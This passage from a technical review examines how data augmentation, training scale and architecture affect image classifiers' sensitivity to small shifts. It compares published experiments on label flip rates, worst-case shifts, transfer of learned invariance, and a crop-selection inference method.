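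They then turned the test pictures upside down, which they had not done in training. Consistency fell to 84.94% for the augmented network and 89.21% for the blurred one. Erasing patches of the pictures also made both networks less consistent, and larger patches lowered consistency more. Networks that choose their subsampling grid by energy stayed 100% consistent even with patches erased.

The results with upside-down pictures are only weak evidence that augmentation teaches just partial invariance. The share of disagreeing pairs rose about sevenfold for the augmented network, from 2.2% to 15.1%, but it also rose about sixfold for the blurred network, from 1.8% to 10.8%. The blurred network had not learned its stability from shifted pictures, so a failure of learned invariance cannot explain its decline. Both networks labelled only about 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly, so many of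 those pictures were probably near-ties between classes. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary network trained without shifts, so it doesn't show how much of augmentation's benefit remained.

Azulay and Weiss tested one-pixel shifts on three ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first was trained without augmentation, the second on pictures shrunk by random amounts and placed at random positions on a black background, and the third on pictures enlarged by random amounts and then cropped. They measured each network's flip rate, mean absolute change and accuracy at a range of picture sizes.

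Each kind of augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes used in training. Azulay and Weiss saw no evidence that the networks had learned general translation invariance from the shifted copies.

This experiment is better evidence for partial invariance than the link between typicality and flip rates in ImageNet networks, because the experimenters controlled what each network saw. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the two training sets also differed in their borders and level of detail. Accuracy also depended on the range used in training, so difficulty may again explain part of the instability. Gunasekar found more generalisation in a different test, where training with random crops that shifted images by up to 4 pixels improved accuracy under much larger shifts.

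Measurements inside networks also show a partial gain. *SEIS* (2026) compares networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which includes shifts, rotations and changes of size. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, still far from full invariance. The test used the same family of transformations as the training, so unfamiliar transformations cannot explain the shortfall.

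### Random shifts and the worst shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how well augmentation protects against the most harmful transformation. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to roughly 10% of their size (3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet), and filled the empty areas with black pixels.

One test applied a single random transformation to each picture. Another used a grid search to measure adversarial accuracy over 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. Neighbouring shifts on the ImageNet grid are 12 pixels apart, so the grid search did not test one-pixel shifts. The scores also measure accuracy, not how often the label changes.

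A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, 63% after a random shift and rotation, and 31% under the grid search. Training with added random shifts and rotations raised accuracy under the grid search to 34% at best.

The paper's most successful method reached 56% and had two parts. During training, it drew ten random transformations of each picture and trained the network on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. At test time, the network classified several randomly transformed copies of the picture and returned the most common label.

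These well-known figures combine shifts with rotations. Engstrom and colleagues also tested shifts alone, without the vote at test time:

| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Unaltered | Random shift | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 70.81% | 66.75% | 45.17% | 16.52% |
| Standard, with random crops | 75.96% | 73.24% | 60.42% | 31.42% |
| Added random shifts and rotations | 65.96% | 70.27% | 45.72% | 32.90% |
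| Hardest of ten transformations | 76.14% | 74.42% | 61.18% | 52.76% |

The worst shift alone lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while the worst combination of shift and rotation lowered it by about 45. Training with ordinary random crops had already reduced the loss from shifts considerably, since the worst shift lowered accuracy by about 26 points in the network trained without them.

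Adding more random transformations then lowered worst-shift accuracy from 60.42% to 45.72%. Much of this drop reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell by ten points. The network did better on randomly shifted pictures than on unaltered ones, which suggests that it had adapted to the shifted, black-edged pictures it was trained on.

Training on the hardest of ten transformations undid this damage, but the resulting network's worst-shift score was less than one point above the standard network's. Nearly all of its improvement in the combined test must therefore have come from better resistance to rotation. The rise from 31% to 56% is good evidence that better training helps against rotations and shifts together, but little evidence that it helps against shifts alone.

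Augmentation worked much better on CIFAR-10. When a ResNet was trained without random crops, the worst shift lowered its accuracy from 90.34% to 46.07%. Accuracy under the worst shift was 66.17% with standard crops, 79.01% with added shifts and rotations, and 83.01% with training on the hardest of ten shifted and rotated copies of each image.

Some of the accuracy loss could come from content that leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by padding the images with black pixels so that no content was lost, then training new networks on the padded images. On CIFAR-10, training with random crops raised accuracy under the worst shift from 47.94% to 83.38% and reduced the gap from accuracy on unaltered images from about 42 points to 8. Since the padding kept all the content in the frame, random crops must have made the networks much less sensitive to shifts.

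On padded ImageNet pictures, the worst-shift score was 8.87% after training without crops, 28.03% with standard crops and 45.33% with added shifts and rotations. The extra augmentation helped here but had hurt in the ordinary test, so whether it helps depends on how the experimenter treats the image edges.

In another CIFAR-10 test, the benefit depended strongly on how the edges of the pictures were filled. A network trained with black edges scored 59.87% under the worst shift and rotation when the test pictures also had black edges, but 40.55% when the edges were filled with reflected parts of the picture. Training on a random mixture of both edge types largely removed this weakness.

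### Why training protects the average more than the worst case

Training with augmentation minimises the average loss over pictures and shifts:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(T(Iᵢ, Δ)), yᵢ)]

Here f gives the class probabilities, yᵢ is the correct label of image Iᵢ, ℓ is the loss on a single copy, and E is the average over random shifts Δ. Each term compares one shifted copy with the correct label, not with another shifted copy. Training therefore favors matching predictions across shifted copies only because all the copies share a label.

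That pressure can be weak. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at eight positions and 0.30 at a ninth, where a wrong class gets 0.70. With the usual loss, −ln p, the average is

(8 × 0.010 + 1.204) / 9 ≈ 0.143

A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.867 at all nine positions never changes its label, but it has the same average training loss as the other network, which changes its label at one position in nine.

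*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) separates the part of the loss that comes from such variation. The paper studies rotations in three dimensions, but the same algebra holds for shifts. If p(Δ) is the network's output after shift Δ, μ is its average over all shifts, and y is the target, the squared error splits into two parts:

E[(p(Δ) − y)²] = (μ − y)² + E[(p(Δ) − μ)²]

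The last term is the variance across shifts, so augmentation penalises variation, but only on average. If the output is 0.8 lower at one position in 100 than at the others, the variance is only about 0.006, even though the label may change at that position.

Random sampling also leaves most crops out of training. A typical training run passes through ImageNet 90 times, so a network is trained on at most about 8% of the 1,089 possible crops of any one picture and has to generalise to the rest.

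Training on shifted copies can eliminate most of the label changes for a picture and still leave some. If the label changes at eight of 24 shifts before this training and at one of 24 afterwards, the picture's flip rate falls by seven-eighths, but its worst-case score stays the same because one shift still changes the label.

In the combined test by Engstrom and colleagues, a random shift and rotation lowered the standard ImageNet network's accuracy by about 13 points, and the worst combination lowered it by about 45. After training with added augmentation, a random transformation no longer reduced accuracy, but the worst one still reduced it by 33 points. Most images were misclassified under only a small share of the transformations on the grid, although a significant minority were misclassified under at least a fifth.

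The difference is sometimes smaller. Standard random crops on ImageNet reduced the drop from a random shift by about a third, from 4.1 points to 2.7, and the drop from the worst shift by slightly more, from 25.6 points to 15.5. The worst shift still caused a drop nearly six times as large as a random one.

### Adding a comparison between copies

If the missing comparison is part of the problem, adding it to the loss should help. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tried this with a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their loss has the form

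ℓ(f(I), y) + λ · D(f(T(I)), f(I))

where T(I) is a transformed copy, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. For D they used either the squared distance between the outputs or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

They tested the networks on the same 775 combinations of shifts and rotations as Engstrom and colleagues. Plain augmentation with random shifts and rotations gave a worst-case accuracy of 58.29%. Adding the comparison term, still with random transformations, raised it to 73.50%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 89.93% to 89.33%. When they kept this term but applied the label loss to the transformed copy, as plain augmentation does, worst-case accuracy was almost the same, at 73.22%. The comparison term is therefore the likely reason for the gain.

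Training on the hardest of ten transformations raised accuracy further, to 71.17% without the comparison and 77.47% with it. The higher figure is still about 13 points below the same network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test set, which probably overstates the new method's benefit a little, but they found that a wide range of values worked. Their scores do not separate shifts from rotations, so some or even most of the gain may be on rotated images, as it was in the ImageNet experiments.

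Researchers disagree about the best measure of difference. Wang and Wu (2022) favoured the squared distance, combined with worst-case augmentation, in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. Yang and colleagues generally got better results with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their tests with random transformations, however, both measures beat plain augmentation by more than 13 points, so including a comparison seems to matter more than which measure is used.

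Changing the architecture can remove instability that remains after training. Michaeli and Soudry trained a standard vision transformer (XCiT-Small) and their alias-free version of it with nearly the same recipe. The worst cyclic shift of up to six pixels lowered the standard network's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, and the alias-free network's from 81.8% to 81.3%. The alias-free network took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard one.

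Augmentation greatly reduces sensitivity to shifts but does not eliminate it. The remaining sensitivity is small for random shifts on CIFAR-10 and much larger for the worst shift on ImageNet. The one-pixel flip rates of 5% to 14% for ImageNet crops also occur despite augmentation, since standard training already includes random crops. None of these experiments compared one-pixel flip rates on ImageNet with and without such crops, so it is unknown how much higher the rates would be without them.

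## Does learned invariance carry over to new positions and new objects?

Augmentation does not eliminate all label changes, but several groups have concluded that training data can teach a network to ignore shifts, and a few of their results look almost perfect. Most of these groups tested whether a network recognises an object at a position where it never appeared in training, often many pixels away, rather than counting label changes.

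### Training data compared with pooling and filter size

Kauderer-Abrams used his translation-sensitivity maps to find out where invariance comes from in small networks that classify handwritten digits. He built five networks with one or two convolution layers and up to two pooling layers, and trained each of them twice, once on 50,000 centred images and once on a shifted set of the same size. The shifted set held four copies each of 12,500 of the centred images, with each copy moved at random by one to ten pixels along each axis.

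Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred digits. This held even when the network trained on shifted digits had one convolution layer and no pooling, and the other had two convolution layers and two pooling layers. Deeper networks were more stable when trained on shifted digits, but adding layers made no consistent difference for networks trained on centred digits. In a further test with four convolution layers, filters five pixels wide gave more stability than filters three pixels wide, but the training set again mattered more.

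This is good evidence about the networks he compared, but their architectures were unlikely to make any of them invariant. Each ended in a layer with separate weights for every position in the feature map. Two pooling layers reduce his 40-pixel frame to a map 10 positions wide, so a ten-pixel shift moves the pattern two and a half positions, onto different weights. This kind of pooling cannot compensate for that, but global average pooling might.

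### New positions on a padded canvas

Gunasekar, who had objected that earlier tests changed more than the object's position, used larger networks and the padded canvas. A CIFAR picture can sit at 17 positions along each axis of that canvas, or 289 in all. The networks trained with the pictures in the centre, apart from any random crops, and Gunasekar then measured accuracy on the whole test set at each position:

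accuracy at shift Δ = (1/N) Σ 1[f(T(Iᵢ, Δ)) = yᵢ]

where yᵢ is the correct label of picture Iᵢ. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best and worst positions gave these results:

| Version of ResNet-18 | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 90.85% | 81.82% | 9.03 points |
| Group normalisation, no augmentation | 91.48% | 87.97% | 3.51 points |
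| Group normalisation, flips and crops of up to 4 pixels | 95.96% | 95.63% | 0.33 points |

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using averages recorded during training, and Gunasekar suggests that these averages no longer fit when the pictures move. Group normalisation calculates its averages from each picture separately. Switching from batch to group normalisation removed more than half of the loss, and augmentation removed nearly all the rest.

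The crops moved the training pictures by at most 4 pixels, but accuracy held up at shifts of 8. Even 1-pixel crops brought convolutional networks close to this result. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel pictures, training with 4-pixel crops protected these networks' accuracy at shifts of up to 16 pixels. Gunasekar calls this "meta generalization", because training on small shifts also helps with larger ones.

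The network's stride may explain this. This ResNet-18 has a total stride of 16 input pixels, which is about 3.4 pixels in the original CIFAR image before it is enlarged. Larger shifts therefore mostly repeat the alignments between image and sampling grid that smaller shifts produce. A network that has learned to treat those alignments alike has little left to learn from larger shifts, except near the edges of the image.

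Networks without this structure needed more augmentation, as the explanation would predict. Gunasekar also tested CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, which consists largely of fully connected layers. Without augmentation, their accuracy fell by as much as 30% to 50% at the worst positions. Training with a richer mixture of augmentations, which combined the 4-pixel crops with changes of colour and shape, erased patches and blended pictures, raised CaiT's accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 pictures from 77.58% to 97.25% and made it robust across the canvas. On TinyImageNet, CaiT stayed robust until the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to about 20 pixels, and ResMLP until about 14, both well beyond the total of 8 pixels used in training.

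### New objects at untrained positions

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether a network that learns an object at one position can recognise it elsewhere. They shrank each object to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the left edge of a black 224 by 224 canvas. Once a network had learned the objects there, they tested it on the same objects all over the canvas, so that only the position was new.

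Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 from scratch on 26 handwritten letters at the left edge of the canvas. It then labelled about 5% of letters correctly across the canvas, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. When they started from a VGG16 already trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 84%, so tolerance to position had carried over from photographs to letters.

ImageNet training could have helped in ways other than teaching invariance, so another experiment used simple pictures instead of photographs. VGG16 was trained on letters placed all over the canvas, then on digits at the left edge only. It recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas, so what it had learned from shifted letters carried over to digits.

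Their results also qualify Kauderer-Abrams's conclusion about architecture. VGG16 with global average pooling reached about 98% accuracy across the canvas without earlier training on shifted objects. ResNet-50 did poorly without such training, even though it has global average pooling as standard. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern over the canvas, a pattern researchers generally attribute to strides.

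Further training can undo the learned invariance. In one test, networks first learned to recognise computer-rendered objects across the whole canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After more training on the same kind of object at the left edge only, average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%. Biscione and Bowers blame catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network has already learned.

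They checked this by comparing features before and after the second round of training:

invariance = (T − U) / (1 − U)

The invariance measure compares T, the average cosine similarity between the features of an object and of its shifted copy, with U, the average similarity between different objects. It is 1 if shifting changes nothing and 0 if shifting changes the features as much as swapping the object would. In untrained networks it was nearly always below 0.2. After training on one set of shifted objects, it averaged 0.83 on other sets. It then fell when the networks trained at a single position, so this second round of training damaged invariance they already had.

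### Limits to transfer between classes

The same researchers found conditions under which transfer failed. They divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG16 with only two letters in each. Every area contained objects, but the network recognised letters only where it had trained on them. In another test, the letters T to Z appeared only in the upper-right quarter and A to S only in the rest. The network again failed to recognise A to S in the upper-right quarter. When some letters were shown everywhere, the network still did not gain full invariance for letters confined to that quarter.

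In these tests, the network could use a letter's position to help identify it. This may be why transfer failed here but worked when every letter in the first round appeared in every position.

Other work suggests that such clues are not the only obstacle. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied datasets with a few large classes and many small ones, and found that networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even after rebalancing. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin (2024) used rotated digits, with some digits shown at every angle and others at only some. Convolutional networks and transformers failed to generalize to the angles missing from the second group. Rotation is harder than translation for a convolutional network because its filters repeat across positions but not across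 angles.

How far invariance carries over also depends on how different the new pictures are. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted cut-out photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations, including translation. They then measured the distance between the features of two versions of a picture that differed only in that transformation, as a fraction of the distance between two random pictures. Lower values mean more invariance:

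| Test pictures | Trained without transformations | Trained with the tested transformation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects used in training | 0.39 | 0.14 | 64% |
| New objects | 0.42 | 0.15 | 64% |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 22% |

The benefit carried over in full to new objects of the same kind. On random patterns and real CIFAR pictures, only about a quarter to a third of it remained. Speicher and colleagues conclude that networks keep medium to high invariance, which seems too strong a claim for the last three rows. The figures average over all 18 transformations, including blur and changes of colour, so invariance to translation alone might carry over better or worse.

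Two studies of very small networks disagree on whether learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar images. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer network without convolutions on digits at three horizontal positions. With augmentation it labelled 96.2% correctly, compared with 96.6% for a version with built-in invariance. But its class scores still changed a lot with position, and the learned invariance deteriorated quickly when they blended the digits with pictures of clothing. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that a two-layer network trained on digits stayed about as invariant on a completely different dataset. That network was trained to minimise squared error rather than a classification loss, which may explain the different result.

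### Sources of invariance in ImageNet networks

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, carried the question to ImageNet. They first trained ResNet-18 with different kinds of crop and tested every version on ordinary central crops:

| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central crop, fixed size | 63.49% |
| Central crop, random size | 67.84% |
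| Random position, fixed size | 67.93% |
| Shifted by up to 30%, then cropped in the centre | 69.14% |
| Random position and random size | 70.05% |

Shifting the training pictures by up to 30% gave about 86% of the gain from the full procedure. So large a benefit is surprising if a convolutional network's design already handles shifts. However, the test pictures were not shifted, so part of the gain may come from training on more varied pictures.

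Bouchacourt and colleagues measured invariance by comparing the features of a picture and its transformed copy with the features of two random pictures. Training on ImageNet made both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer more invariant to translation, even when ResNet-18 trained without augmentation. Standard augmentation increased translation invariance slightly further. Its effect on invariance to most other transformations was weak or inconsistent, and it barely changed invariance to size. They conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data, and that augmentation strengthens invariance to translation in particular.

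The transformer was slightly more invariant than ResNet-18, even though it isn't convolutional. It was also more accurate, at 80% against 70%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Another measurement from the same study fits the photographer's-bias hypothesis. When software outlined the main object in each training picture, the objects were close to the centre and varied much more in size than in position. If the photographs themselves vary little in position, it makes sense that artificially shifting them would help.

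### Stability relative to noise

Petrini and colleagues credit training with a different kind of stability. They compared the effect of their smooth deformations, which displace the interior of a picture by about a pixel, with that of random noise that changes the pixel values by the same total amount:

R = median ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

Here τx is the deformed picture, η is the noise, and f is the network's output. Before training, R was close to 1, so the networks responded about equally to deformations and noise. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern designs, but it stayed near 1 or rose in most tests of simpler networks.

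Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, R tracked the test error ε closely, with a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales:

ε ≈ 0.2 √R

Under this formula, a network with a quarter of another's R has half its error. Petrini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without random shifts of up to 4 pixels and found that the shifts made only a small difference to R. Most of the change in R must therefore have come from learning to classify the pictures.

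But R can fall without the output changing less under deformation. Larger training sets made the networks more sensitive to noise, which increased the denominator of R. Sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) attribute the growing noise sensitivity to pooling, where noise accumulates after passing through ReLU.

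The median also describes a typical picture, so it can stay low even when the network's output changes sharply on a minority of pictures. Petrini and colleagues reached the same conclusions using averages, but neither the median nor the average counts label changes. A network can therefore become much more stable relative to noise and still change its label on some pictures after a one-pixel shift.

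### How steady accuracy can hide changes of label

Gunasekar's nearly constant accuracy also leaves room for label changes, because a network can make its errors on different pictures at different positions. Suppose it mislabels a share e₁ of the pictures at one position and e₂ at another, and b is the share it gets wrong at both. The share it gets right at exactly one position is

e₁ + e₂ − 2b

All of these pictures change label. Those in b may also change, from one wrong label to another, so the total share D that changes label satisfies

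e₁ + e₂ − 2b ≤ D ≤ e₁ + e₂ − b

The overlap b can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two errors, as long as e₁ + e₂ is no more than 1. If nothing else is known, this gives

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ D ≤ e₁ + e₂

The augmented ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.04% at the best position and 4.37% at the worst. Its predictions at those two positions may therefore differ on as few as 0.33% of pictures, if it fails on almost the same pictures at both, or as many as 8.41%, if it fails on entirely different ones.

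The true figure is probably well below the maximum, since some pictures are hard to classify at any position. In tests by Zhang and by Chaman and Dokmanić, CIFAR-10 networks trained with data augmentation gave the two images different labels in only about 2% to 3% of shifted pairs.

On ImageNet the bound is much looser. A ResNet-50 with a 24% error rate at each of two positions could change its label on up to 48% of pictures without any change in accuracy. The one-pixel flip rates of 5% to 14% are well below that limit.

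Accuracy at each position, like consistency, is a poor guide to the worst case. With an error rate of about 4% at each position, every picture would be misclassified at least once within 25 positions if the errors never overlapped, and Gunasekar's canvas has 289 positions. Real errors do overlap, so it is very unlikely that every picture fails somewhere, but the accuracies alone cannot rule it out.

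### Other differences between the studies

The shifts differ greatly in size. Biscione and Bowers moved objects by up to about 170 pixels, to positions where no object had appeared during training. An ordinary VGG16 fails there because its final layers have separate weights for each position, and training with objects at all positions corrects the failure. A one-pixel shift leaves the object almost where it was, so this training won't necessarily stop one-pixel label changes. Even Gunasekar's smallest step covers several pixels at the network's input, so the results don't isolate the effect of a one-pixel input shift.

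Most of the near-perfect results also come from small datasets with few classes. Letters and digits on a black background have little of the fine texture of photographs, and a classifier has only 10 or 26 labels to confuse. Gunasekar left out the full ImageNet dataset because it would require too much computation. After augmentation, flip rates on CIFAR-10 are low in every group's tests, so the two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to.

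Gunasekar's test pictures closely resemble the training pictures, and Azulay and Weiss also found very few label changes for the most typical ImageNet pictures. In Azulay and Weiss's augmentation experiment, the benefit largely stopped outside the range of sizes used in training. Gunasekar deliberately avoided this kind of change.

### What the two sides agree and disagree on

Both sides can accept that ordinary convolution with strides does not guarantee invariance, that training on shifted pictures makes networks much more stable, and that this stability extends to positions outside the training range and to new pictures similar to the training pictures. Gunasekar also concedes that augmentation gives only "weak supervision" about invariance and that biases in the training samples limit it, which is close to Azulay and Weiss's argument.

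Researchers still disagree about how general the learned invariance is. Biscione and Bowers regard it as a "deep" perceptual rule that a network can apply to very different objects, and the transfer they found from letters to digits supports this. Azulay and Weiss think it depends on how closely new images resemble the training images, and the steep loss in Speicher and colleagues' tests on CIFAR and random patterns fits that view better. Both could be right about the cases they studied, because letters and digits resemble each other far more than a centred photograph resembles a cluttered scene.

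They also differ on what a network has to achieve. A network that had learned a separate, accurate cat detector for every position would satisfy Gunasekar's measure. But if those detectors failed on different cats, the network would not suit someone who needs the same answer from one video frame to the next. Researchers could measure how often this happens on Gunasekar's canvas, without any new training method, by recording each picture's predicted label at all 289 positions and counting the changes between neighbouring positions.

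## Tests on models trained with very large datasets

If classifiers learn invariance only for pictures like those in their training set, one remedy is a training set so large that most new pictures resemble some in it. Training on billions of photographs taken for many purposes might bring partial invariance close to full invariance in practice.

### The argument from scale

Gunasekar suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". Model priors are the assumptions that engineers build into an architecture, such as the repeated filters of a convolutional network. Shifman and Weiss quote this remark and a similar one by Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Radford's group expected very large and general training to produce more robust systems.

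Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to have smaller equivariance errors, which supports this hope. However, the errors grew on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Scale can mean more data or a larger model, and the two may have different effects. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) also found that translation equivariance rises with accuracy on ImageNet. But reducing the model's capacity increased equivariance, as did augmentation and convolution. Both studies measured how smoothly a network responds to movement, so neither shows how often large models change their labels.

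### One-pixel shifts of ImageNet photographs

Shifman and Weiss counted changes in prediction directly, shifting the crop by up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels on 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose object stays in view in every crop. Two of the models they tested are relevant to the argument that training on very large datasets makes classifiers less sensitive to such shifts. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on two billion captioned pictures. Meta's DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of pictures without labels.

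They compared these with ResNet-50 and with two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet in the usual way. They also tested AFC, the alias-free network that Michaeli and colleagues had built from the smaller ConvNeXt. It is invariant to cyclic shifts by design. The results for one-pixel shifts were:

| Model | Label consistency | Worst-case robustness, label | Worst-case robustness, nearest neighbour |
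|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 96.10% | 89.79% | 59.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 97.92% | 94.35% | 65.58% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 62.42% |
| AFC | 99.05% | 97.28% | 89.77% |

In the five ordinary models, a random one-pixel shift changed between 2% and 6% of labels. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than ResNet-50's, although OpenCLIP had trained on more than a thousand times as many images. DINOv2 was much more stable, but ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable still on every measure and at every shift size. The gap between those two is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

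AFC was by far the most stable under one-pixel shifts. A random shift changed about 1% of its labels, compared with 3.9% for ConvNeXt-T. However, AFC was less accurate on these images, at 74.9% against 78.3% for ConvNeXt-T.

For both models, one-pixel shifts changed more than half as many labels as random shifts of up to nine pixels. The one-pixel shifts changed 2.4% of DINOv2's labels, and the larger shifts changed 4.1%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 5.5% and 8.4%. This fits the explanation from sampling theory, because even a one-pixel shift changes how the picture lines up with the network's grid.

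DINOv2 is a transformer, so its grid consists of square patches. As the crop moved across a picture, the probability of the correct class rose and fell in a regular pattern, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to these patches. In a related test, *Grid2Matrix* (2026) divided images of 512 by 512 pixels into small cells and measured how well each cell's contents could be recovered from a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into features. Cells inside one 16-pixel patch were easier to recover than cells split between patches. The experiment varied the size of the cells and did not move the picture, but a one-pixel shift can also push a small detail across a patch boundary.

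### What the 40% figure counts

The 40% in Shifman and Weiss's abstract counts new nearest neighbours under the worst one-pixel shift, as noted earlier. Their results contain three lower figures for the same models and the same pictures:

| Change after a one-pixel shift | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift | 2.40% | 5.56% |
| Label, worst shift | 6.55% | 14.63% |
| Nearest neighbour, random shift | 15.23% | 18.02% |
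| Nearest neighbour, worst shift | 37.58% | 42.99% |

The abstract's figure of 11% for how often one-pixel shifts can fool networks designed for cyclic shifts also seems to concern retrieval. The worst shift changed AFC's nearest neighbour for 10.2% of pictures, but its label for only 2.7%.

The nearest neighbour can change even when the model still recognises what the picture shows. In one example, Shifman and Weiss cut 1,024 overlapping crops from a photograph of a baby with a lens cap. DINOv2's features changed enough between crops that the nearest neighbour alternated between four pictures, which Shifman and Weiss note resembled the original.

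A cyclic shift had almost no effect in another test of DINOv2's features. *What DINO saw* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the frozen features for segmentation, the task of labelling each region of a picture, and reports a score of 0.762 for ordinary pictures and 0.760 after the shift. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, so, like accuracy, it can stay about the same even when individual predictions change.

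### Data, model size and training method

Shifman and Weiss describe DINOv2 as trained on billions of images, but this appears to be an overstatement. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, was trained on 1.7 billion images, a much larger set than DINOv2's. Of the two models compared, OpenCLIP is therefore the only one clearly trained on billions of images, and it was the less stable.

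The two models differ in other ways, so that doesn't show that more data is harmful. DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for several random crops of the same picture, a direct comparison between copies that ordinary augmentation lacks. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. Captions can mention an object's orientation or the viewpoint, so keeping that information can help CLIP find the right match.

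Shifman and Weiss also measured OpenCLIP's accuracy differently, by comparing pictures with labelled examples, while most of the other models used a trained linear classifier. OpenCLIP scored 69.3% and DINOv2 scored 84.1%. A less accurate classifier probably has more near-ties between labels, so some of OpenCLIP's label changes may come from the classification method.

The two ConvNeXt networks allow a cleaner comparison of model size. The larger one had fewer label changes under random shifts (2.1% against 3.9%) and more stable neighbours. Bruintjes and colleagues found that reduced capacity increases equivariance, which seems to conflict with this result, but both can be true. A larger network may respond more to movement and still keep the same label if its top class scores further above the others.

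Testing on ImageNet also favours networks trained on it. If learned invariance depends on familiarity, ConvNeXt-L should be most stable on these pictures, and the benefit of broader training might appear only on others. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 on two other datasets. DINOv2's labels were less stable on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, than on ImageNet. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, its worst-case robustness for the nearest neighbour was 74.9%, higher than the 62.4% on ImageNet. The retrieval score depends on which pictures the model can choose from, so the higher figure may be weak evidence about how the model responds to the shift.

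Shifman and Weiss compared finished models that differ in almost everything, not only in training data. Their results show that training on billions of pictures is not enough to remove the sensitivity, but they don't show how much it helps. To measure the effect of data alone, researchers would have to train one architecture by one method on, say, a million, a hundred million and two billion pictures, then measure each version's flip rate on the same test set.

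### Choosing the crop at inference

Shifman and Weiss proposed a remedy that works with any trained classifier and needs no further training. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every smaller crop within a picture and gives the classifier only the crop with the highest score. That score must also be higher than those of the eight neighbouring crops. If the picture moves by a pixel, the same crop usually remains inside the frame and still has the highest score. The classifier then receives the same pixels as before, so its answer does not change.

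Consistency matters more than the choice of crop, so both versions of the scoring rule depend only on the pixels inside the crop, and neither needs to find the object. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random weights, adds up the products and takes the remainder after division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs of a certain size.

The guarantee comes from counting crops. Suppose the picture is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide, and an adversary may move the picture by up to Δ pixels in each direction. If the winner is equally likely to be any of the available crops, worst-case robustness is at least

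((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

Shifman and Weiss used pictures of 224 pixels and crops of 140. With a one-pixel shift, the picture and its shifted versions contain 87² or 7,569 different crops between them, and 83² or 6,889 of these appear in every version. The bound is therefore

(83 / 87)² ≈ 0.910

or 91.0%. The true figure can be higher, because the classifier may give two different crops the same label. For shifts of up to nine pixels the bound falls to 42.3%. It is also an average over pictures. A particular picture whose best crop lies at the edge can still fail.

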